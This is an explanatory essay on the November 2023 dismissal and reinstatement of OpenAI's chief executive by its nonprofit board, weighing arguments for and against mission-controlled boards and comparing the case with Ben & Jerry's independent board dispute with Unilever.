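# The 2023 OpenAI crisis as an argument against nonprofit and safety-motivated boards

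## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and who controlled the company

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday the board had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

Boards dismiss chief executives fairly often, but this dismissal became a standing example in arguments about AI companies because of the kind of board that carried it out. The directors ran a charity that controlled the business, and investors who had put billions of dollars into OpenAI could neither choose nor remove them. Their first duty was to a stated public purpose, not to investors' returns, and a board with that duty is a mission board. People have disagreed ever since about whether the episode counts against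 mission boards in general, and much of the disagreement depends on legal arrangements that few outsiders had looked at before the dismissal.

### A charity on top of a company

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would work, in its early words, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. It relied on donations for a few years, until the cost of computing power exceeded what donors would give. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff, and that no existing legal form it knew of struck the right balance between raising that money and serving the mission.

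OpenAI devised a structure that kept the charity and its board in place and put a for-profit company beneath them. It moved the staff and the business into the company and invited investors to buy in. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company because each investor could earn only up to a fixed multiple of the money they put in, which was 100 for the first round. TechCrunch gave the example of an investor who put in $10 million and would reach the cap once the stake had returned $1 billion. If that stake returned $3 billion in total, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would receive the other $2 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected later rounds to get lower multiples.

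The terms on control are the ones that matter for what happened in 2023. They applied from the first day, while the cap mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. The charity wholly owned a small management company that had the power to run the for-profit business, so the charity's board controlled both the charity and the business. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

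OpenAI was open with its investors about this. Its paperwork for investors and employees opened with a large purple box of warnings. In the notice that every investor received, reproduced in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), OpenAI warned that they could lose their whole contribution, that they would be wise to regard it "in the spirit of a donation", and that nobody could be sure what role money would play once AGI existed. Investors and employees also signed agreements that the company's obligation to its Charter, which sets out the principles behind the mission, came first, even if they lost their entire stake.

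Investors put in money anyway. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, later raised its commitment to as much as $13 billion, and came to own 49% of the for-profit company. The charity, employees and other investors, including several prominent venture-capital funds, shared the remaining 51% through a holding company that the charity controlled.

### To whom the directors answered

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors and can replace them, an arrangement called shareholder governance. The Delaware Supreme Court, in a passage that Not For Private Gain (2025) presented to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, described shareholders' powers as electing directors, sometimes removing them, and approving or rejecting fundamental transactions. Shareholders do not run the business, but a director who ignores them for long can expect to lose the seat. In an ordinary company,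 the holder of 49% of the shares would have a lot of influence over who sits on the board. At OpenAI, Microsoft had no board seat, no vote and no board observer.

The charity's certificate of incorporation made its directors its only members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. Charity boards commonly fill their own vacancies, but it was unusual for such a board to control a business with outside investors.

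OpenAI's directors also had a legal duty to its mission. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a defined beneficiary or purpose. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and, through the company, to its shareholders. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described the duty of nonprofit directors to a jury in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that nonprofit corporations have no owners and that their directors owe care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission. He also said that choosing and judging the chief executive is among a board's most important jobs, and that directors may properly dismiss a chief executive who they conclude is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, so what he said about OpenAI's own conduct deserves some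 caution, but his description of the general duty is orthodox. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, by Michael Peregrine, Robert Louthian and Charles Elson on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives much the same description and adds that the law makes the board, not the chief executive, responsible for the conduct of the business.

OpenAI also wrote the duty into the for-profit company's operating agreement, the contract that sets out how such a company is governed. The agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. An investor would have had little legal basis for complaint even after losing everything because of a decision the directors had made in good faith for the sake of the mission.

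OpenAI's directors answered to the attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity was incorporated, and of California, where it held its assets. Those officials can act against directors who betray a charity's purpose, but not against directors who merely show poor judgement. Fried and Reiter use "accountability" in a stricter sense, to mean that investors have the power to replace the people in charge. In that sense, OpenAI's directors were accountable only to themselves.

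The directors also depended heavily on Altman, whom they were supposed to supervise. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed him, said in a video deposition played at the 2026 trial that she had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about a body designed to withstand investor pressure. She said it could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement in October 2025, but the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors.

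### The six directors

On the morning of 17 November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI and three did not.

| Director | Occupation in November 2023 | On the board since |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman (chair) | Co-founder and president of OpenAI | 2017 |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 2015 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | 2017 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | April 2018 |
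| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur; adjunct senior management scientist at RAND, a research organisation | 2018 |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy and research grants at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | September 2021 |

D'Angelo had been chief technology officer of Facebook, and McCauley had run GeoSim Systems, which builds 3D models of cities. Sutskever, a former Google researcher, also led OpenAI's project on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The three outsiders drew no pay for their seats, according to Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman*, and held no shares in the company, so they had no financial reason to give way to investors and no money of their own at risk if the company failed.

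The board had nine directors at the start of 2023, according to *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber pieced together from tax filings and archived web pages the day after the dismissal. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, left in March, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president. The remaining six directors did not fill the three seats. The vacancies mattered because the bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague without warning, and a majority took only four votes on a board of six, instead of the five needed on a board of nine.

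Loeber's timeline is also evidence of how little outsiders knew about OpenAI's directors. He could find no announcement of McCauley's appointment. In March 2019 an OpenAI blog post listed Zilis as a director, while the company's new homepage, published the same day, listed someone else in her place. Shareholders in a listed company get the names of the candidates before they vote. Outsiders had no vote on OpenAI's directors, and OpenAI did not always tell them who had been appointed.

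Toner's path to the board drew particular attention because of its connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, part of which prioritizes catastrophic risk from AI. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to the movement. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's founder, Holden Karnofsky, had joined OpenAI's board. He resigned in 2021 because his wife was helping to start a competitor, Anthropic. Toner joined at about the time he left, and Loeber supposed that Karnofsky had picked her for his seat, a reasonable inference from the dates and their shared employer.

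Some of the angriest reactions to the dismissal came from accelerationists, who believe that AI should be developed as fast as possible and that caution does more harm than good. They see a director who worries about catastrophe as dangerous, even when she is right about the chief executive.

### Five days

At noon on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman on a video call that it was removing him as chief executive and as a director. Every director except Brockman joined the call. OpenAI (2023) then published the board's explanation, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement included no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned the same day. Microsoft had learned of the decision only minutes before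 the public did.

Over the weekend Microsoft, the venture fund Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the board to bring Altman back. On Sunday 19 November the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former head of the livestreaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive. Late that night Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

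Late on 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director who stayed on from the old board (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman did not regain his own seat until March 2024.

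The following week, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer at board meetings and that a committee of directors would oversee an independent review of what had happened.

### Two lessons from one failure

The board formally controlled OpenAI. No court stopped the directors, and no investor could vote against them. During the crisis, the columnist Matt Levine, quoted in Fortune (2023), said that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, "But they have the money". He added that the directors could go on controlling OpenAI's legal entities for as long as they liked, but there would be little point if everyone who worked there had left for Microsoft.

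Observers drew two opposed lessons. One, based on accountability, is that mission boards are dangerous, because a handful of people whom no outsider had chosen and no investor could remove nearly destroyed a company worth some $80 billion by acting on their own idea of its purpose. On this view, directors answerable to shareholders would have been safer, because they would have had to consider the people who would bear the loss.

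The self-regulation reading is that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but when it tried, financial pressure and staff opposition forced it to back down within five days. On this reading, if a structure designed to resist investors failed the first time it was seriously tested, restraint has to come from outside the company.

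On both readings, the board failed. They differ on whether its directors had too much power or too little, and so on whether the danger is a board that investors cannot stop or a company that its own board cannot stop.

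## The investors' and accelerationists' case: the wrong people held the power

Within days of the dismissal, Vinod Khosla, whose firm was the first venture-capital investor in OpenAI, argued against the directors in an op-ed for The Information, a technology news site. He wrote that the weekend illustrated his existing belief that "the wrong boards can damage companies". He thought fancy titles can give people a false sense of understanding how entrepreneurs innovate, and cited Helen Toner's title at Georgetown as an example. He called effective altruism the directors' "religion" and said that misapplying it could have delayed enormous benefits from AI, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. Khosla believed the best companies follow the vision of founders who "put everything on the line". He admitted that some founders do harm, but argued that "the benefits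 of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones".

Accelerationists were blunter. On Saturday 18 November Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism, a name that plays on effective altruism. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) collected this and other posts from the weekend. An account called "Beff Jezos" claimed that effective altruists had always planned to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." and that nobody would trust them again. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, wanted Altman back, a board of "founders and investors who have skin in the game", and an ordinary for-profit corporation to replace the nonprofit. He also wanted his ally Elon Musk to receive shares in return for Musk's early donations.

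The accelerationists' slogans reflected a belief that delaying AI does harm. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds quotes Andreessen, who declared in October 2023 that deaths AI could have prevented if nobody had held it back are "a form of murder". Dodds also identifies Beff Jezos as the engineer Guillaume Verdon, who had written that the only options were acceleration or death.

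### The argument in steps

None of these men set out every step, but their complaints fit together into an argument:

1. The outside directors owned no part of OpenAI, so a ruinous decision would cost them no money.
2. They had little experience of running companies, so they were more likely to make such a decision.
3. They believed in a purpose that could justify any commercial loss, so the prospect of a loss would not stop them.
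4. Investors could not remove them, so the people who stood to lose could not stop them either.
5. People under so little restraint should not control a company on which many others depend.
6. So the power should have belonged to people with money at stake.

Steps 1 and 4 describe the trustees of almost any charity, and nobody thinks a museum is dangerous because its trustees have no financial stake in it. The argument is persuasive because of step 3 and the billions of dollars other people had invested in OpenAI. Step 6 also claims more than the earlier steps support. Even if these directors were a bad choice, showing that investors or founders would have been a better one requires a separate comparison.

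### Money and experience

Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, did have money at stake. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he put his holding in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to Parameter. OpenAI was worth roughly a tenth as much in November 2023, but if he already held most of those shares, his stake was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He told the court that he had raised his concerns about Altman because he feared that OpenAI could be "destroyed". Step 1 is therefore true of the three outside directors but not of Sutskever, whose vote gave them a majority.

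A rule that only people with money at stake should hold power would also have disqualified Altman. He had no equity in OpenAI, as Fortune (2023) noted the day after his dismissal. Khosla's description of a founder who has risked everything fits Altman poorly, at least financially.

A large stake also doesn't guarantee that its owner pays attention. The argument assumes that people watch over what they stand to lose, but Vinod Khosla, its best-known advocate, said he did not. In 2019 his firm, Khosla Ventures, paid $50 million for 5% of OpenAI, twice as much as he had put into any first investment in 40 years. He said on stage in December 2023 that OpenAI had been "almost impossible to diligence", meaning to investigate before investing, because of its unusual governance. *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line* (Mathews, 2023) also reports his admission that he invested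 without considering that the nonprofit board, and not Altman, was in charge. He had been close enough to Altman to assume that nothing like the dismissal would happen, and said he "probably should have worried about it" but didn't.

The vote to dismiss Altman is also hard to blame on inexperience. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a newsletter essay of 20 November 2023, blamed a "relatively inexperienced and potentially ideologically motivated board" that had panicked, while conceding that nobody yet knew over what. But Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* pointed out that half the people who chose to dismiss him held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had helped to found. These were Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo. D'Angelo had the longest business record of any director, and he stayed on after the vote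 with everyone's agreement.

Inexperience better explains how the board carried out the decision, and the investors had a strong witness on this point in Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. He testified in May 2026 that he had known nothing of the dismissal beforehand. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported his view that a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". Afterwards he asked the directors for incidents or details behind their statement that Altman had not been consistently candid. The Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI* quoted him telling the jury that he never received "a specific answer". He called the affair "amateur city" and suspected jealousy or poor communication.

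Nadella had reasons to tell it this way. Musk was also suing Microsoft, for helping OpenAI's leaders betray the charity, and Nadella would seem less likely to have controlled the board if it had not kept him informed. When Musk's lawyer confronted him with his podcast remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", Nadella said he had been talking about the technology. But the main facts do not depend on his word. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* reported in November 2023 that he had heard about the firing only a few minutes before Altman did, and the board's public statement contained no examples. His theory about jealousy deserves less weight, because he offered it as a guess when the directors had not explained themselves.

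Under shareholder governance, Nadella would probably not have been surprised, because a director from Microsoft would have learned of the plan before the vote. But a mission board can also call its largest investor and explain its reasons without giving up any of its power. Nadella's testimony is therefore good evidence that these directors handled the dismissal badly, but much weaker evidence that someone else should have had the power to dismiss Altman.

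### A company that could die for its mission

That weekend, OpenAI's executives, pressing for Altman's return, told the directors that their decision could bring down the company. Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission, a remark that alarmed investors more than anything else.

Accounts of Toner's words differ. Futurism, citing The New York Times, reported a preference, saying she held that it would fit the mission better for OpenAI to be destroyed than for Altman to run it again. Other press reports have her say only that a collapse would be, or could be, consistent with the mission, which describes what the board was permitted to do. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Former OpenAI Director*, Toner later told The Wall Street Journal that the board's aim was "to strengthen OpenAI" and that managers had suggested the directors could be held responsible for a collapse.

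OpenAI's own documents support the milder sentence. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Its founders had therefore imagined circumstances in which the company should step aside.

The investors' objection still holds despite this. In an ordinary company, bankruptcy counts as failure whatever the directors believe, and it happens soon enough for someone to be blamed. If a board can count its company's ruin as a success, that ruin is no evidence against the board, and the effect on humanity may be impossible to measure for decades. Mistaken directors could carry on in good faith until the company was gone. Mission boards need to answer this part of the case most, and it would hold even if every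 director at OpenAI had been wise.

The directors' actions are evidence against the charge that they were indifferent to the company's survival. They looked for someone else to run it, negotiated through the weekend, and gave way when the staff threatened to leave. If they had been indifferent, they could have kept their seats and let the staff leave.

The accelerationists' belief justifies extreme measures in the same way. If holding back AI amounts to murder, almost any risk taken to develop it quickly is justified, and an accident would no more refute the accelerationist than a bankruptcy would refute Toner. The two sides differ mostly in how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Khosla told a conference in December 2023 that the risk of sentient AI killing everyone was about the same as that of an asteroid destroying the planet, and "not worthy of a conversation" (Fortune, 2023). He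 thought China a far greater danger. If he is right, a board with the power to sacrifice the company for safety puts a great deal at risk to prevent almost nothing, but if the risk is a few per cent, that could be a small sacrifice for the protection it gives. Facts about corporate governance cannot settle which estimate is right.

### What the investors had agreed to

The most obvious reply to the investors is that OpenAI had warned them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". heise online's *Investments are donations* found the warning on the company's public website. The operating agreement also allowed OpenAI to put all its cash back into research without any obligation to investors. Rose Chan Loui, a scholar of nonprofit law, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that OpenAI used to call Microsoft a "minority owner" on its website. In December 2023 OpenAI clarified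 that Microsoft had only an interest in the profits.

During the crisis, Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board paying the investors their capped return, saying goodbye, and going back to work for humanity. In his account, which Willison (2023) reproduced, the investors wailed, but "that is what they agreed to, and they had no legal recourse".

OpenAI's leaders and backers had advertised the nonprofit board's control of the company. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023. Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled the remark after his return, in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Microsoft, too, used the nonprofit as a selling point until the board did something it disliked. On 10 November, a week before the dismissal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked a conference in Paris whether people would have more confidence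 in technology from a nonprofit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being". According to The Economist, he was praising OpenAI at the expense of Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

Nadella resisted the word "donation" at the trial. He said there had been a clear commercial element from the outset, according to the CNBC account reposted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. A Microsoft executive put the company's revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion by March 2025. An investor can still make a commercial deal, and hope to profit from it, on terms that let the other side put something else ahead of profit. Unlike smaller investors, Microsoft had also protected itself with a perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology, short of AGI, so Nadella could tell the jury that "It all just doesn't disappear" if OpenAI imploded.

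Because the investors consented to the arrangement, they can't complain that the directors cheated them. Their consent is a weaker answer to the claim that the arrangement was unwise, because people often agree to bad arrangements, and Khosla's admission suggests that at least one sophisticated investor never took the board's power into account. A collapse would also have hurt people who had agreed to nothing, including the businesses that had built products on OpenAI's models and the more than 100 million people who used ChatGPT every week. Their position is the strongest support for step 5, but they would have had no vote under shareholder governance either.

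Most of those who spoke up for the investors had money or allies in the dispute. The Information disclosed Khosla's stake beside his op-ed. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* reported that investors were already working to reverse the decision while these statements were appearing, and that Altman was telling them he wanted a new board and governance structure if he returned. These interests do not make their argument wrong, but their agreement adds little to it, because investors in a company about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion would have wanted Altman back whichever theory of governance was true.

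### Three different claims

In his op-ed, Khosla conflates three claims, one against effective altruists, one against nonprofit control and one in favour of founders, as does much of the later commentary. Each claim has a different remedy, and one of those remedies is incompatible with shareholder governance.

If effective altruism was the trouble, a nonprofit could choose other directors and remain in full control. Beff Jezos gave this advice, telling founders to "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". But a board picked for its accelerationism would be as ideological as the one he was attacking, and investors would find it no easier to remove. Blaming effective altruism is also factually weak, since only two of the four directors who voted for the dismissal had deep ties to the movement.

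Khosla's own history makes it awkward for him to object to directors who serve a cause. He has said that he backed OpenAI partly because he wanted a second serious AI effort in the West and feared Chinese dominance. *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described his reasoning as more geopolitical than financial. Khosla sent his own investors a letter of apology, admitting how foolhardy the investment looked. He was willing to risk other people's money for a purpose beyond returns, so he disagreed with the directors partly about which purpose to serve.

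Only the claim against nonprofit control supports shareholder governance. Its strongest advocate was Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery. In *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, published on 20 November 2023, he wrote that the crisis had destroyed the myth that a company should be anything other than a for-profit corporation. Thompson blamed OpenAI's charter rather than its directors. Their job was not to make money, and they had concluded that Altman was not serving the mission, so they were doing their duty under the charter when they dismissed him.

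Thompson had two reasons. First, Altman's lack of equity made him nervous. In a passage he had drafted earlier that month and then cut, he wrote that making money and answering to shareholders holds "the more messianic impulses in check". On this view, people who want to transform the world are easier to live with when others can measure their performance. Second, Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into many of its products and found that its partner was "a fundamentally unstable entity to make deals with". He added that the directors had no leverage because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers. OpenAI, though devoted to safe AI, was about to hand its work, and probably much of its staff, to Microsoft, one of the world's largest for-profit companies.

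The reason about Altman has held up better than the one about Microsoft. Thompson was writing when Altman seemed certain to join Microsoft with much of the staff, but that prospect was gone two days later. OpenAI's for-profit company was worth nearly $1 trillion by April 2026, so the nonprofit's control had not deterred investors. In October 2025 investors won ordinary stock without a cap, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains, but not the power to choose the directors. They seem to have cared more about the limit on their profits than about their lack of votes. One company's crisis is far too little evidence for the claim that only for-profit corporations work, and Thompson himself was wary of a story that so neatly confirmed what he already thought.

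Khosla wanted boards to stay out of the way of founders like Altman, whereas Thompson wanted shareholders to restrain them. Shareholder governance gives a founder no special protection from dismissal. The investor Ron Conway called Altman's dismissal "shocking" and "irresponsible" and compared it with Apple's removal of Steve Jobs. But Apple in 1985 was a listed company whose shareholders elected its directors. If removing Jobs was a mistake, shareholder governance, which is supposed to be safer, did not prevent it.

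Venture-capital investors remove founders often enough that two law professors, Yifat Aran and Elizabeth Pollman, have studied the practice. Aran and Pollman also ask why stock-market investors accept companies where some shares carry many more votes than others. Such shares can produce founder control, in which founders hold most of the votes regardless of how much of the company they own. Swarts reports in *Add 'Getting Altmaned' to the Growing List of Concerns Among Startup Leaders* that after Altman's return, many startup founders looked for ways to protect their companies and their own jobs at a time when investors had the upper hand. They concluded from OpenAI that they should make themselves harder for anyone, including investors, to remove.

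Khosla's calculation about good and bad founders comes naturally to a venture capitalist. If one investment returns a hundred times its cost, the investor can lose everything on ninety-nine others of the same size and still break even. An investor can lose only the money put into a bad founder but can gain many times that amount from a good one, so it pays to back founders freely and forgive the failures. The harm a bad founder does to customers, employees and the public has no such limit, and another founder's success does not compensate them.

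Critics of effective altruism cited Sam Bankman-Fried constantly that November because he had been a prominent supporter of the movement. He also founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that, as Obsolete noted, had almost no institutional safeguards. In 2018 early employees at his trading firm, many of them effective altruists, tried to force him out over dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They lacked the power to do it, so they resigned. His case may well count against effective altruism, but it is at least as strong an argument against letting founders run companies that nobody can remove them from.

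In March 2026 Khosla also objected to a founder, telling Fortune that Musk had seemed to want OpenAI as "a private fiefdom, with him in charge". The account was second-hand, and he told his interviewer to take it with a grain of salt. But if only good founders are worth having, somebody has to be able to identify the bad ones and remove them. Shareholders or a mission board can do that by voting, but nobody can when the founder has control.

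## The scholars' case: directors who answer to nobody

Khosla and the accelerationists objected mostly to the people on OpenAI's board. But in a May 2026 paper, Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that a board like OpenAI's is risky whoever sits on it, and that it can damage the cause it exists to protect. Their version of the accountability reading is more careful than anything the investors offered.

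Fried and Reiter use the term "self-appointed mission guardians", or "guardians", for directors who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission.

### Too little or too much

A company that installs guardians does so, on their account, because its designers believe three things:

1. The company should benefit society at large, and not only its owners, staff and suppliers.
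2. Directors whom investors appoint will not run it that way, because investors choose and pay them to raise the value of the shares.
3. Guardians can represent society, even though society neither chooses them nor can dismiss them.

Fried and Reiter criticize the last belief most. Economists call a director an agent, someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. A principal usually controls an agent through rewards and the threat of dismissal. Shareholders can use both, since they can pay directors partly in shares and vote them out. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals".

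By design, investors cannot dismiss guardians. The mission is also too open-ended for a contract to pay guardians a bonus for serving it. Accountants can report a company's profit every quarter, but nobody has a comparable figure for how far OpenAI has made AGI benefit humanity. Shares in the company would give guardians an incentive to put profit first, so OpenAI kept most of its directors from holding any.

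Other scholars had mostly expected guardians to do too little. Fried and Reiter cite Roberto Tallarita, who wrote in the Harvard Business Review in 2023 that even creative governance would struggle to tame the profit motive. They also cite a 2025 Harvard Law Review note that predicted "amoral drift", partly because employees paid in shares want the share price to rise. An AI company needs new money, powerful partners, a contented founder and loyal staff, and all of these needs push directors towards profit. Directors with only their convictions to help them resist that pressure will tend to give way.

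Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that the same missing controls also permit the opposite mistake. A guardian with strong convictions can impose large costs on investors without bearing any itself, and if the guardian's plan is also bad for the mission, nobody can stop it.

When Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield controlled Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker they founded, they were also its largest shareholders, so a political cause that reduced profits cost them money too. An owner with a fifth of the shares pays 20 cents of every dollar that a cause costs, while a guardian who takes over from the owners and holds no shares pays nothing.

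The theory does not predict whether guardians will be too timid or too aggressive. A timid board would support the older criticism and an aggressive one would support Fried and Reiter's, so it is hard to think of a bad outcome that would count against both. The argument therefore depends heavily on its cases.

A board that gives up profit for its mission may be doing what its designers wanted, so harm to investors alone does not show that it failed. Fried and Reiter therefore use the term "double trouble" for guardians who harm investors and also defeat their mission as they themselves understand it. They say this has happened twice, at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023.

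### Ben & Jerry's and the licence in Israel

Cohen and Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in 1978. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to share control of it.

The agreement created an 11-seat board. Unilever filled two of the seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors elected one another and their successors, and could lose their seats only if a majority of them requested it. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the company's finances and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it directed the company's charitable giving. It could also block any use of the trademark, including a licence, that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential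 integrity.

For about two decades the board and Unilever kept their quarrels private. In 2008, by the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, after the directors objected. The directors sometimes considered suing but didn't.

The quarrel that became public was over Israel. The businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In about 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales beyond those borders. Anuradha Mittal, who ran the nonprofit Oakland Institute, became chair in 2018, and in July 2020 the board told management to plan to end distribution in Israeli settlements. On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that sales in the occupied territory were inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired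 at the end of 2022.

In the same announcement, the company promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had chosen, added that promise against the board's wishes, and the directors told NBC News that the statement did not reflect their position. Zinger could not simply stop supplying the territories, because Israeli law forbids a business to discriminate between customers by location. Fried and Reiter conclude that leaving the territories would have meant leaving Israel altogether, and they call the decision an "Israel boycott" throughout, although the company's public statement was narrower.

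### What the dispute cost Unilever

More than 30 American states had passed laws against investing in, or doing business with, companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of the stock, and Florida, Texas, Illinois, Colorado and Arizona also announced sales. Seven Republican senators urged Unilever to reverse the decision. Two groups of claimants brought class actions in Israel, the Israeli competition authority opened an investigation, and Zinger sued in the United States. Unilever shareholders also sued, alleging that the company had misled them about the dispute, but a court dismissed that case.

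Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6% in July 2021, cutting its market value by almost $10 billion. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced in September 2022 that he would retire. Fried and Reiter place both events during the battle and add that the loss far exceeded the value of Ben & Jerry's itself.

Their own footnotes make the connection look weaker. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the fall, and the Business Insider headline they cite for the fall attributed it to rising commodity prices. The Reuters headline they cite for Jope's departure mentioned the "GSK debacle", his failed attempt to buy a drug company's consumer-health business, and the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz. Peltz had also told Jope to end the boycott, so these causes overlap. New York's holding was less than a thousandth of Unilever, which was then worth about $150 billion.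 The dispute certainly hurt Unilever through legal fees, lost management time and lost political goodwill, but the share price is poor evidence of how much.

There is better evidence that the directors defeated their own aim of ending sales in Israel and the territories. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring to him what he needed to keep making and selling the ice cream there, including the rights to the Hebrew brand names but not the English trademarks. He had been a licensee with six months left on his contract, and he now owned a business that could continue the sales indefinitely.

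The directors voted 5–2 to sue Unilever over the transfer, with Unilever's two appointees voting against (Fortune, 2022). Unilever answered that the deal had already closed. The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human-rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to buy from a Palestinian almond collective, and in 2023 it specified that it would buy $2 million a year for at least ten years.

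Fried and Reiter list these payments among the costs to Unilever, as money the directors extracted through "hold-up power". They do not count them as a gain for the directors' cause, although several million dollars for Palestinian farmers and human-rights groups looks like one. On paper, the money makes the directors' defeat less complete than "double trouble" implies, but they had trouble collecting it. Mittal chose groups that support boycotts of Israel, Unilever refused its consent, and an arbitrator decided in March 2024 that the refusal was reasonable. The directors sued again in November 2024 over the payments and public statements about Israel that they said Unilever had blocked.

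### How the owner got rid of the guardians

In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the charity's trustees had resisted an audit. The foundation had been receiving about $5 million a year. In December Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate listed business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company.

Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws as it took over. A new nine-year term limit, applied retroactively, disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. Another new rule required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independents resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, leaving only the owner's two representatives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). In a statement in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling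 in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, the company said its changes followed the merger agreement and standard corporate governance, "nothing more than that". Mittal sued for defamation in March, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026).

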